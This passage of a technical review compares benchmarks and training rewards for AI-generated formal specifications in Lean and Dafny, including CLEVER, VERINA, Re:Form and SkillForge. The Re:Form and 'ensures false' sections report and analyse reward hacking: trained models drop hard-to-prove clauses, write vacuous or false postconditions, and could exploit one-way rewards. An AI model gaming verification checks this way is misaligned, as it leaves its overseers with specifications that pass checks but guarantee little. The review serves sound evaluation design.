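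Problem 139 has a similar gap. The program has to multiply together all the factorials from 1! to n!. To avoid stating the product, the reference requires that the result divided by n! equals the program's own answer for n − 1. But Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. For n = 2 the correct answer is 2! × 1! = 2, but the reference also allows 3, because 3 divided by 2 rounds down to 1, which is the answer for n = 1. Claude 3.7 produced a 35-line proof that a correct program meets this reference, but an incorrect program could meet it too.

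A requirement seems easier to get wrong when it is stated indirectly, and the reviews did not catch these two cases. Sosso and colleagues audited the benchmark in 2026 and judged 80 of the 161 references to be arguably wrong.

The indirect style also affects the form of the theorem. In a worked example from CLEVER's prompts, the program f has to return the absolute value of x. The reference states this indirectly. Among other things, it requires f(−x) = f(x) and, when x is not negative, f(−x) + f(x) = 2x, which together give f(x) = x. The generated specification is "−x if x is negative, otherwise x". To derive the reference from this, we have to apply the generated specification to −x as well as to x. So, like the two Fibonacci specifications, these are equivalent over whole programs but not input by input. For example, a program that returns 5 on 5 and 0 on −5 satisfies the generated specification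 at 5 but violates the reference there.

For some tasks, Thakur and colleagues instead used inductive definitions, which are sets of rules for deriving that a given output belongs to a given input. Problem 160, for example, asks for the value of an arithmetic expression. Python programmers can get this from the built-in function `eval`, but the reference specification needs several layers of rules to make multiplication take precedence over addition.

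The restriction applies only to the references, so a model may put the answer into its own specification and then copy it into the program, as happened with `x + y` in problem 53. The model still has to connect that expression with the reference, but it does this work in the proof of equivalence instead.

### Ten minutes per problem

Thakur and colleagues gave each model 600 seconds per problem. The model goes through the four steps in order and repeats each one until Lean accepts the output or the time runs out. Unused time carries over to the next step. The score, "pass@k-seconds" with k = 600, is the fraction of problems solved within the time limit. A time limit, unlike a limit on attempts, allows comparison between approaches that differ in model size and speed.

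In step 1, Lean can only check that the specification compiles. According to the paper's pseudocode, the model then keeps that specification and spends its remaining time trying to prove the equivalence. If it wrote `impl x y ≥ x + y` for problem 53, the theorem is false and no number of retries will help. If the model were sent back to step 1, it could copy the reference, which it has seen by then.

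The score treats such a specification the same as a correct one whose proof the model did not find in time.

### Results in May 2025

Thakur and colleagues tested four language models with few-shot prompting, giving them one or two examples of each step. For steps 2 and 4, they also tested two of the models with COPRA, an agent that searches for a proof one tactic at a time using feedback from Lean. A specification or program counts as certified in the table if Lean accepted the corresponding proof. The last column gives the average number of lines in those proofs.

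| Model and method | Specifications that compiled | Specifications certified | Programs certified | Solved end to end | Lines per proof: equivalence / correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 84% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 / 6 |
| o4-mini, few-shot | 83% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 30 / 14 |
| Claude 3.7, few-shot | 87% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 38 / 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 71% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 26 / 14 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76% | 3 | 6 | 1 | 26 / 11 |
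| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81% | 2 | 14 | 1 | 31 / 14 |

No method certified more than 3 of the 161 specifications or 14 of the programs. Problem 53 was the only one that any method solved end to end.

Most specifications compiled, but this is weak evidence that they agreed with the references. Compile rates were already high in 2025 and had little room to rise. In October 2026, *Beyond Type-checking* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, using CLEVER's prompting method, wrote specifications that compiled for 145 of the 161 problems, or 90%.

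Thakur and colleagues conclude that equivalence proofs are longer and harder to find than correctness proofs. They suggest this is because a correctness proof can often follow the structure of the program, whereas an equivalence proof has to relate two abstract statements. The proofs in the table fit the claim about length, but there are only one to three equivalence proofs per method, and they mostly concern different problems from the correctness proofs. The times support the conclusion less clearly, since in four of the six rows the models took less time on average to find a successful equivalence proof than a successful correctness proof. The researchers' own proofs for a separate set of five practice problems don't fit the claim about length, with equivalence proofs of 29 to 82 lines and one correctness proof of 309. It seems safer to conclude that models of the time could rarely prove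 equivalence than that equivalence is harder to prove in general.

The data do not really support CLEVER's suggestion that the end-to-end score was so low because problems with manageable equivalence proofs tended to have difficult correctness proofs, and vice versa. Claude 3.7 with COPRA certified 2 specifications and 14 programs. If these successes had fallen on problems at random, we would expect about 0.2 problems to have both, and one did. The small number of successes of either kind is enough to explain the low end-to-end score.

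### Later scores and releases

Sosso and colleagues found that agents built on models from 2026 solve up to 59 of the 161 problems end to end by CLEVER's own criterion, although these agents had better tools and at least an hour for each attempt at a step. In May 2026, the official *CLEVER Leaderboard* did not include this result and still listed 1 of 161 as the best score. Of its two newer entries, GPT OSS 20b with COPRA also solved only problem 53, and GPT-5 mini with a specialised proof model solved none.

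Other groups have worked only on step 4, with the reference and a program supplied. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reported proofs for 54.0% of the problems in March. By October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) had proofs for all 161, at a total cost of about $100 with GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the programs, and the researchers had checked them by hand. Proving that a program meets a given reference is therefore no longer much of an obstacle on tasks of this size, but neither result involves writing a specification or proving two specifications equivalent.

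The benchmark has also changed, which complicates comparisons over time. Sosso and colleagues found errors in version 1.4.0 in an early experiment, and the maintainers have since corrected some of them. PyPI's *recent updates for clever-bench* (2026), the release feed for the benchmark's Python package, lists version 1.5.0 and then 1.6.0, dated 4 April 2026. CLEVER's creators have accepted all the findings of the full audit and are incorporating the corrections into the next release. Such corrections might explain how Yao and colleagues proved all 161 correctness theorems even though the audit had classed four problems as infeasible, two of them because they depend on open conjectures.

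## VERINA: four implications, tried by proof and then by tests

CLEVER counts a specification as correct only if a model proves it equivalent to the reference, which models almost never did in 2025. VERINA, the other Lean benchmark from that year, also tries proof first but uses tests if no proof is found. This fallback makes a large difference for OpenAI's o4-mini. With few-shot prompting, the model proved equivalence for 2 of CLEVER's 161 specifications, or 1.2%. On VERINA, Ye and colleagues credited it with sound and complete specifications in 51.0% of attempts, although a prover could confirm only 3.7%.

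### The tasks and their tests

Ye and colleagues took 108 of the 189 tasks from two collections of Dafny programs. They translated 49 into Lean by hand and 59 with the help of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, whose output they inspected and corrected. The other 81 came from a lab assignment in a theorem-proving course, where students chose problems from sites such as LeetCode and solved them in Lean. Models generally did worse on the student problems.

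Each task has a plain-language description, a program, a reference precondition and postcondition, and a set of tests. Some of the original descriptions were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so the researchers expanded them. The median description is now 110 words long, whereas the entire description of one CLEVER task is "Add two numbers x and y." A longer description should leave fewer reasonable interpretations, which matters when a generated specification has only one reference to match.

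At least two authors reviewed each task. For 46 tasks, the authors proved that the program meets the reference specification, which also shows that those references are satisfiable.

A *positive test* is a valid input with its correct output. The median task has 5, and together they run every line of the reference program. A *negative test* is either an input that the precondition should reject or a valid input with a wrong output. The median task has 12. The researchers made the negative tests by altering positive ones and checked that the references accept all the positive tests and reject all the negative ones.

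Most of the negative tests are wrong outputs. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which later enlarged the test suites, reports that the average task had 12.69 wrong outputs but only 0.65 invalid inputs, so at least a third of the tasks had no invalid input. Some tasks cannot have one. Every natural number has an integer square root, for example, so the precondition of the task that computes it has nothing to reject.

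The model writes a specification from the description and the function's signature (the names and types of its inputs and output). It doesn't need to see the reference specification, because the evaluator looks for the proof. In some runs the model also received the reference program, which made little difference: o4-mini scored 50.6% with it and 51.0% without. A model could copy the program into its specification, but Ye and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the results.

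### From proof to tests

The evaluator separately checks the soundness and completeness of the precondition and of the postcondition. Each of these four properties is one of the implications derived earlier. A specification counts as sound and complete only if it passes all four checks.

For each relation, a language model first tries to write a Lean proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the relation holds for every input and output, and the evaluator does no further checks on it.

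If there is no proof, the evaluator checks the implication on the test cases alone. This makes the problem much simpler. Soundness of the postcondition, for example, requires P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) → Q(x, y), where P and Q are the reference's conditions and Q̂ is the generated postcondition. If y is a correct output, Q(x, y) is true and the implication holds whatever Q̂ says. If x is valid and y is wrong, then P(x) is true and Q(x, y) is false, so the implication holds exactly when Q̂ rejects y. The evaluator therefore only has to ask whether Q̂ rejects the wrong outputs. The other three relations simplify in the same way:

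| Relation | Test cases used | What the generated specification must do |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition sound | valid inputs | accept them |
| Precondition complete | invalid inputs | reject them |
| Postcondition sound | wrong outputs for valid inputs | reject them |
| Postcondition complete | correct outputs | accept them |

At this stage, the evaluator compares the generated specification with a set of labelled examples and no longer uses the reference's formulas. The reference matters only because it agrees with the examples' labels.

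Once concrete values are filled in, Lean can often compute whether a formula is true, using a command called `decide`. This may fail when the formula also contains variables of its own, as in "for every position i" or "there is a list s such that". The evaluator then uses *property-based testing*, in which a tool called Plausible generates up to 1,000 random values for those variables and looks for a counterexample. The program's input and output still come from the test suite, so this step does not try the specification on any new inputs.

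Random search can refute "every i has this property" by finding one i without it, but it can't refute "some i has this property", since that would mean checking every i. The evaluator therefore also runs the whole procedure on the negation of each relation. The search may then find an i with the property, which refutes "no i has this property" and shows that the original statement is true. If only one of the two runs gives a definite answer, the evaluator uses that answer.

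There are four possible verdicts:

- *Holds*: Lean accepted a proof.
- *Does not hold*: the evaluator found a counterexample.
- *Might hold*: there is no proof, but the relation passed the tests.
- *Unknown*: neither proof nor testing gave an answer.

A result of "might hold" counts as a pass. Ye and colleagues show the unknowns as error bars, which run from the score with every unknown counted as a failure up to the score with every unknown counted as a pass.

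One postcondition by o4-mini shows how a result can be unknown. The task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and the postcondition contained a condition on every possible list of integers. Lean cannot go through infinitely many lists, and Plausible could not settle the question by sampling them. The specification may be good, but this evaluator cannot confirm it without a proof.

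### Removing an element from an array

The task `removeElement`, used earlier to illustrate the strength of preconditions, also shows how the tests work. The program removes the element at position k, and the reference precondition is k < size. The reference postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and each later element has moved one place to the left.

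For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Ye and colleagues list three wrong outputs:

- [1, 2, 4] is too short;
- [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before position 2;
- [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong element at the end.

Each of these outputs breaks exactly one clause of the reference postcondition. If a model writes the same postcondition but omits a clause, its postcondition will accept the output that breaks that clause, and the evaluator will mark the postcondition as unsound.

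The two generated preconditions discussed earlier are each off by one. For the same array, a positive test with k = 4 shows that k < size − 1 is unsound, and a negative test with k = 5 shows that k < size + 1 is incomplete.

Both verdicts depend on a test exactly at the boundary. Both preconditions correctly accept k = 2 in the positive test, so that test would not reveal either mistake. Another negative test in the paper uses the array [1] with k = 2, but it would not reveal the mistake in k < size + 1, because 2 is not less than 2. Only an input where k equals the size of the array shows that this precondition accepts too much. A prover would not need anyone to think of the boundary, because the implication has to hold for every array and every k.

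A single mistake can also make a postcondition both unsound and incomplete. In another task, the program must return the smallest single-digit prime factor of n, or 0 if there is none, and the reference requires 0 when n is 0. The postcondition o4-mini wrote ignores this case. Since every prime divides 0, it rejects the required answer 0 and accepts 2. A positive test with result 0 shows that it is incomplete, and a negative test with result 2 shows that it is unsound.

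### How often the prover settles the question

In 2025, Ye and colleagues had two models write specifications and then try to prove them sound and complete. The models almost never succeeded in proving either property.

| Specifications by | Sound and complete according to the tests | Proved by o4-mini | Proved by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

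These rates are for whole specifications, so they don't show which of the four relations is hardest to prove.

A further experiment breaks down the verdicts on o4-mini's specifications by method. Of all specifications, 3.7% passed by proof, 38.7% by direct evaluation of the test cases, and 5.7% by property-based testing. More than nine in ten of the specifications that passed did so without a proof, so the original VERINA score is essentially a test score.

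Ye and colleagues give two reasons to trust the tests. Whenever a proof succeeded, the tests agreed with it. They also inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and judged the tests right in all 20. This is reassuring, but 20 correct verdicts out of 20 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

Raising the number of random values that Plausible could try from 10 to 1,000 reduced the unknowns from 10.5% to 7.2%, and raising it further to 2,000 changed nothing. More random values do not help much because they vary only the inner variables of a formula. If the suite lacks the input that would expose a mistake, such as k = 5 above, this sampling cannot supply it.

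### The results of 2025

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten general-purpose models, with 52.3% of its specifications sound and complete. The table gives its score on each relation.

| Relation | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition sound | 88.7% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Precondition complete | 82.0% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Postcondition sound | 60.2% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 23.1% |
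| Postcondition complete | 57.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 23.1% |

Postconditions were much harder than preconditions, but few failed because the evaluator found a counterexample. It found only 1.8% of o3's postconditions to be too weak. Far more did not compile, often because models used incorrect syntax or nonexistent library functions, according to Ye and colleagues. Much of the shortfall in o3's score of 52.3% therefore came from errors in Lean and from postconditions that the evaluator could not decide, rather than from misunderstanding the tasks.

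Ye and colleagues observe that more capable models often write more complicated specifications, which leads to more unknowns. Counting unknowns as failures therefore puts these models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini had almost no unknowns, since most of its postconditions did not compile and the rest were presumably simple.

### Later scores and larger test suites

Newer models do better, particularly if they can revise their work. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0% when it wrote a specification directly and 86.6% with the paper's system, VeriSpecGen. The system splits the description into separate requirements, generates tests for each, and has the model repair whichever part of the specification fails its tests, for up to 25 rounds. It does not use VERINA's own tests.

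The gain is real, but it probably overstates how much the specifications improved in meaning. VeriSpecGen checks its specifications in Lean with the same three kinds of test that VERINA uses: correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. A specification that passes these tests compiles and is probably in a form that Lean can test. Many of o3's specifications failed to compile or ended as unknown, so fixing those problems alone could raise the score by many points. Letting Claude revise using only its own judgment, without tests, already raised the score to 72.2%.

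A month later, Bai and colleagues examined how reliable the original tests were. They had several older models write specifications for VERINA's tasks, then had another model write wrong programs designed to satisfy those specifications. They ran these programs on valid inputs and kept an output as a negative test if it differed from the reference program's output and a generated postcondition accepted it. With these and many new inputs, the test suites grew more than 83-fold. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and the average number of invalid inputs rose from 0.65 to 119.

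| Model | Original tests | Enlarged tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.78% | 44.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unknowns counted as failures | 64.55% | 45.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unknowns counted as passes | 77.78% | 50.26% |

GPT-5.5 fell from 130 tasks to 84, losing about a third of its apparent successes. That is hard to reconcile with the original check, in which all 20 verdicts were correct, even allowing for the different models. Perhaps the people who inspected those specifications overlooked the same unusual cases that were missing from the tests.

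Some of the new tests may also be wrong. Bai and colleagues describe a wrong output as one that differs from the reference program's, but some tasks allow several correct answers, for instance when the task description does not say how to break a tie. A good specification could then fail a test because it accepts another correct answer. The true share of good specifications from GPT-5.5 may therefore be somewhat above 44%, though it is probably well below 69%.

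The error bar for Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from about 13 percentage points to 5. Bai and colleagues present this as the evaluation becoming more definite, which is true, but it happened mostly because unknown verdicts became failures, not because Lean got better at deciding difficult formulas. Adding test cases does not settle a case the evaluator could not decide. But if the specification fails one of the new cases, the verdict is "does not hold" regardless of the unresolved one.

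GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model with VERINA results, but they don't provide a usable score. *Beyond Type-checking* tested four ways of prompting it, and 357 of the 469 results that were not passes (76%) came with an explicit error in the evaluation software. With VERINA's own prompting method, none of the 189 specifications passed, although 173 compiled.

### Proof as a practical option in 2026

Proof has become far more practical than it was when Ye and colleagues designed the evaluator. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that wrote specifications for 188 of VERINA's tasks. A specialised prover called Aristotle then tried to prove them equivalent to the references and succeeded for 150, or 80%. The researchers inspected the remaining 38 by hand and attributed each to a difference between the specifications, so Aristotle apparently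 missed no true equivalences. They blamed the reference in 16 of these cases and called the generated specification incorrect in only three.

These 150 equivalence proofs are stronger evidence than VeriSpecGen's 86.6%, even though the percentage is lower, because they cover every input.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prover. *Beyond Type-checking* used the automatic method BEq+ and found equivalence proofs for at most 2.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications on VERINA. The same method failed on CLEVER's integer addition problem, which models had already solved in 2025. Its low success rate therefore reflects the limits of the proof search more than the quality of the specifications.

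Tests are still much faster. In the LeetProof study, checking VERINA's references by property-based testing took 9 minutes and uncovered 13 faults, whereas the equivalence checks with Aristotle took about 8 hours. The two procedures do different jobs, so these times aren't directly comparable. Eight hours for 188 tasks is about two and a half minutes per task, which seems practical for a benchmark but could be slow in training, where a system may have to score many specifications.

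### The case for tests and the case for compulsory proof

When CLEVER passes a specification, there is a proof that it matches the reference on all inputs. A pass in VERINA is usually weaker evidence, because it means only that the available tests did not expose a mistake. VERINA's failures are more informative when they come from a counterexample, which is a specific input or output that shows the mistake, while a failure in CLEVER may only mean that the model did not find the proof.

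Ye and colleagues defend their choice on practical grounds. The provers of 2025 left nearly every question open, so a score based only on proofs would have given very little information about the specifications. They also expected that as provers improved, more of VERINA's passes would come with a proof, with no need to redesign the benchmark. Thakur and colleagues instead set out to avoid relying on test cases, so that Lean would check every success in CLEVER. The results with the enlarged suites suggest that they were right to distrust tests.

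Ye and colleagues also object that CLEVER assumes a sound and complete reference is available, when a developer who had one would have no reason to generate another. This is a fair point about everyday software development, but it applies equally to VERINA, which has a reference for every task. It matters less for a benchmark, whose purpose is to measure how well models write specifications. VERINA's fallback does have an advantage here, since it needs only labelled examples, which a developer could write without a reference specification.

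Sosso and colleagues call CLEVER's check the stricter of the two, but also the more exposed to flaws in the reference. If a reference postcondition lacks a clause that the description requires, and a model includes it, the reference accepts some outputs that the model's postcondition rejects. The two are then not equivalent, so CLEVER gives the model no credit. VERINA's completeness relation is also false in this case, but testing detects this only if one of the positive tests contains an output that violates the missing clause. The positive tests contain correct outputs, so the model will normally pass. With a strong enough prover, the model would fail, because the evaluator also tries to prove the negation of each relation, and here the negation is true. Better provers would remove many undeserved passes from VERINA's scores, but they would also make the benchmark more sensitive to mistakes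 in its references.

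## Implication checks in Dafny, as a score and as a training reward

A training reward has to be much faster to compute than a benchmark score. In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Re:Form* reports a run that went through 4,500 programs about 40 times with four answers each, or roughly 720,000 specifications to score. Aristotle took two and a half minutes per task on VERINA. At that rate, scoring the specifications one after another would take more than three years, whereas the whole run took about 20 hours. Dafny makes scoring at this scale practical because a script can state each implication and leave the proof to the solver.

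### The comparison as a lemma

A *lemma* in Dafny is a statement together with its proof. The `requires` clauses are the assumptions, the `ensures` clauses are the conclusion, and the proof goes between the braces. If the braces are empty, the proof is left to the solver. The following code compares the weak specification of `Largest` with the full one. It uses a sequence instead of an array to avoid some declarations about memory.

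```
predicate RefPre(s: seq<int>) { |s| > 0 }
predicate RefPost(s: seq<int>, r: int) {
  (forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> r >= s[i]) &&
  (exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && r == s[i])
}

predicate GenPre(s: seq<int>) { |s| > 0 }
predicate GenPost(s: seq<int>, r: int) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> r >= s[i]
}

lemma AcceptsReferenceInputs(s: seq<int>)
  requires RefPre(s)
  ensures GenPre(s)
{}

lemma ForbidsSameOutputs(s: seq<int>, r: int)
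  requires RefPre(s) && GenPost(s, r)
  ensures RefPost(s, r)
{}
```

Together, the two lemmas state that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference. For each one, Z3 looks for values that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. The first lemma is true, so none exist. The second is false because of the earlier counterexample, s = [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and r = 100, and Dafny reports that it could not prove the conclusion. Adding the membership clause to `GenPost` makes both lemmas true. To test for equivalence instead, we would write `<==>` between the two preconditions and between the two postconditions.

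When Dafny can't prove a true lemma, a person can add intermediate steps between the braces. A scoring script usually leaves the braces empty, so it treats a true implication that is too hard for the solver the same as a false one. Sun and colleagues give an example in which both postconditions mean that a given element occurs exactly once in an array, but Dafny can't prove them equivalent with an empty proof.

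### What Clover compared

*Re:Form* credits the idea for its check to Clover, a system that Sun and colleagues built in 2023. Clover takes a program, its specification and its description, any of which may be wrong, and runs six checks to see whether they agree. In one check, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the one that came with the program. Unlike *Re:Form*, Clover uses this comparison to test the original specification against the generated one, and in ordinary use it has no trusted reference.

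Part of the evaluation used 60 textbook programs that the researchers wrote with correct specifications, so the check there amounts to a comparison with a hidden reference. GPT-4's version of the specification passed for 51 of the 60 programs, or 53 with ten attempts at each. Most of the failures came from incorrect Dafny syntax. The lemmas compare postconditions only on inputs that satisfy both preconditions, so a difference on invalid inputs does not cause a failure.

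The researchers also made faulty versions by weakening only the specification, and the equivalence check rejected all 60, even with ten attempts. When they also weakened the description in the same way, the check accepted 30 of the 60 with ten attempts, presumably because the description given to GPT-4 now lacked the same requirement. Clover's other checks, several of which also involve the code, caught these cases, and no faulty version passed all six checks.

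Clover also found mistakes in specifications written by other people. Of 33 suitable programs in an existing Dafny collection, it rejected nine, and six of those were faulty. In one, a method was supposed to return whether one list occurs inside another, but its postcondition began with `true <==` where the writer probably meant `result <==`. Everything implies `true`, so the postcondition did not constrain the result.

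### The task and rewards in Re:Form

*Re:Form* made the comparison part of training. The model receives a Dafny program with its specification removed and returns the whole program with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants added. It gets no natural-language description, so it has to work out from the code what the program does.

The data set has about 20,000 programs, most of them translated from Python by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specifications and had up to ten rounds to repair whatever Dafny rejected. The researchers chose it after it succeeded on 55 of 100 trial samples, more than any of the seven other models. People spot-checked some of the results but did not write or correct individual specifications. Each reference specification is therefore another language model's output. Dafny has verified that the code satisfies it, but nobody has established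 that it covers enough of what the code should do.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each one on 3,000 examples so that it learned Dafny's syntax, then used 4,500 more for reinforcement learning and held back 512 for evaluation. There were three rewards:

- The *syntax reward* is for a program that compiles.
- The *verification reward* is for a program that Dafny proves correct against the generated specification.
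- The *subset reward* is for a specification at least as strong as the reference.

With (P, Q) as the reference and (P̂, Q̂) as the generated specification, the subset reward requires Dafny to prove

- P(x) → P̂(x), and
- P(x) → (Q̂(x, y) → Q(x, y)).

These are the two conditions derived earlier, with the second in a slightly different form. The *spec superiority rate* is the percentage of generated specifications for which both hold. The name is a little misleading, since a specification that is equivalent to the reference also counts.

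The condition on preconditions matters because a model can make verification easier by excluding inputs. In one demonstration, the program computes 100 / x, and the trained model's precondition requires that x is not 0 and that 100 is divisible by x. *Re:Form* presents the divisibility requirement as a hidden assumption made explicit, but the code does not need it. If the reference required only x ≠ 0, the first implication would fail at x = 3.

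### Verification alone and the subset reward

The table shows the results on the 512 held-out programs, with one answer per program. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that Dafny verified and the second is the spec superiority rate.

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Syntax and verification rewards | Subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
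| 1.5 billion | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

When trained with the verification reward but no subset reward, the smallest model reached a verification rate of 92.8%, slightly above that of the largest model, which is 28 times its size. But only 20.7% of the smallest model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference. According to *Re:Form*, the models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

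The paper also reports that the superiority rate kept falling during this training, and plots the decline. In its table, however, the rate for every model size ends a few points above its level after fine-tuning, so it may have risen first and then fallen. For the 3-billion model, the verification rate rose by 37 percentage points and the superiority rate by only 4, so most of the newly verified specifications were probably weak.

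Some generated specifications had no content. The appendix shows a constructor for a game board whose postconditions include `-1.111 == -1.111` and `"abc" == "abc"`. In another example, the condition on every element of a list is that it is a number "or true". This clause mentions the program's variables, and a filter that looks only for the text `ensures true` would miss it.

Adding the subset reward raised the superiority rate of the 14-billion model from 37.3% to 55.3%, while its verification rate fell from 92.6% to 85.9%. Some drop is to be expected, since stronger specifications are harder to prove. The gain also carried over in part to a harder test, 300 programs that chain together solutions to several LeetCode problems. There the 14-billion model's superiority rate was 7.7%, compared with 4.7% after fine-tuning alone. (That model also had two extra terms in its training objective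 to keep its answers varied, which slightly lowered the scores on the held-out programs.)

A weakness of these figures is that the subset reward trains the model to raise the spec superiority rate, the same measure used to evaluate it. We should expect a model to improve on the measure it is trained on, so the improvement is only as meaningful as the implication check and the reference specifications, and we have some reason to worry about both.

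*Re:Form* illustrates the effect of the rewards with a program that searches a square grid for a princess, marked `p`, and returns her position. The reference assumes that there is a princess and requires the returned position to contain her. With the verification reward, the model required only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the size of the grid. With the subset reward, it dropped the assumption and wrote two clauses:

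- if both coordinates are −1, there is no princess;
- if neither coordinate is −1, the position is inside the grid and contains her.

The paper calls this postcondition strictly stronger than the reference. It is certainly more informative than the other attempt, but the second implication is false. Neither clause applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so for a grid that contains a princess, the postcondition allows the answer (−1, 0), which the reference forbids. If Dafny accepted the comparison anyway, the reason may be that *Re:Form* inserts it into the program before running the verifier. The proof could then use facts about the code, which probably never returns such a position. A proof in a separate lemma, like the ones above, could not use those facts.

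The references can be odd too. In one failure the researchers analysed, a program processes weather data. The generated precondition requires humidity and pressure to be non-negative, while Claude's reference requires every value, including humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, absolute zero in degrees Celsius. A humidity of −5 satisfies the reference but not the generated precondition, so the comparison correctly finds the generated specification weaker, though a human reader would probably prefer it.

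That case is one of the 60 "weak" specifications among the 115 failures. Common errors in this group included comparisons that Dafny could not parse and missing declarations about memory, so some of the 60 may contain every requirement. In another 51 cases, Dafny could not verify the generated specification, most often because it could not prove a postcondition or loop invariant.

### How `ensures false` exploits a one-way reward

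As the array example showed, a one-way test accepts the postcondition "false". A model rewarded for the two implications alone could therefore get the subset reward on every program by omitting the precondition and writing "false" as the postcondition.

A model could write a false postcondition without using the word "false". One of the postconditions for the game board is that u + v ≠ u + v for all non-negative u and positive v. This clause is false, which makes the whole postcondition false, although *Re:Form* labels the whole list "trivially true". As a formula, the whole postcondition would imply any reference postcondition.

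The verification reward counters this exploit because the code is fixed. If the reference accepts an input x, then by the first implication the generated specification accepts it too. Dafny has proved that the code's output on x satisfies the generated postcondition, so the postcondition allows at least one output on x and cannot be "false". The model could still get "false" verified by writing a precondition that excludes every input, but then the first implication would fail, unless the reference also excludes every input.

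This argument requires the original code and a real proof, but the model in *Re:Form* writes out the entire program again and could change the code. Huang and colleagues, who trained models on the same task, gave no reward for an answer that changed the code or contained an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. Tan used similar checks.

The way the rewards are combined also matters. If a training scheme adds them, a model that can't get any specification verified for a difficult program still gains by writing `ensures false`, because it receives the subset reward. If the scheme rewards strength only after verification succeeds, the model gains nothing by writing `ensures false`.

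*Re:Form* tested a variant, mainly of the 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the syntax and subset rewards but no verification reward. The variant evidently didn't adopt `ensures false` as a general strategy, though these rewards might be expected to encourage it. Its verification rate was only modestly below the main model's and still above the rate after fine-tuning, whereas a model that always wrote `ensures false` would have had a rate near zero. Its superiority rate was about the same as the main model's. Most likely, the fine-tuned model rarely or never wrote `ensures false` to begin with, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. A longer run, or a model with more varied outputs, might well learn the exploit.

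The researchers call this variant their best at exploration. For over 17% of the programs, at least one of its 128 answers contained a new postcondition, compared with about 8% for the main model. They count a postcondition as new if it rules out outputs allowed by the combined postconditions from 128 answers by the fine-tuned model. A false postcondition would easily pass that test, so part of the higher figure may come from postconditions that count as new because they are false.

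### SkillForge: equivalence as a final score

Liu and colleagues' SkillForge involves no training. GPT-5.5 writes a program and its specification from a description in ordinary language. If Dafny rejects the result, the system sorts the error into one of four categories and sends the model a matching repair prompt, for up to five rounds. One of these prompts has the model keep the program unchanged and revise the specification, for example by adding preconditions. The model can therefore reach a verified result by weakening the specification, and the verification rate alone doesn't show how often this happens.

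For this reason the system also compares each result with a hand-checked or published reference. On 178 tasks, Dafny verified 91.6% of the final programs, and 86.5% also passed the equivalence check, so nine programs verified but did not match their references. With a single attempt and no repairs, 62.4% verified and 56.2% also passed the equivalence check. The strongest of the other repair methods reached 85.4% and 78.1% on the same two measures.

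As with the array specifications, requiring equivalence rules out `ensures false` but also rejects harmless additions. One task is to multiply a non-negative integer by 10, and its reference specification requires x ≥ 0. A specification that guarantees a result of x × 10 for every integer would pass the subset check in *Re:Form*, but it fails here because it also accepts −1.

However, the 86.5% may reflect agreement between the programs more than agreement between their specifications. Besides comparing preconditions and postconditions, as described earlier, Liu and colleagues compare the programs' outputs, and the one lemma they print covers only the outputs. It states that the reference function and the generated function return the same value for every x ≥ 0. Dafny can normally use a function's body when it proves a lemma about that function, so this proof would succeed even if the generated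 function had no postcondition. The printed form also works only for functions, and 51 of the tasks are methods, which a Dafny lemma cannot call in this way.

The results also contain a small inconsistency. The paper analyses 36 tasks that a competing agent failed and SkillForge solved, but the agent's reported verification rate of 82.0% implies only 32 failures in total. This hardly affects the overall ranking, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from differences of a few tasks.

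### SpecRL: rewarding the rejection of wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues kept the task from *Re:Form* but replaced the reference specification with tests. For each program, a language model proposes inputs, and the program runs on them to produce the correct outputs. The model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow, such as 14 and 100 in the array example. The default is five inputs with three wrong outputs each. After removing duplicates and broken tests, they had about 12 tests per training program. Building 58,256 tests for the training and evaluation programs cost about $250.

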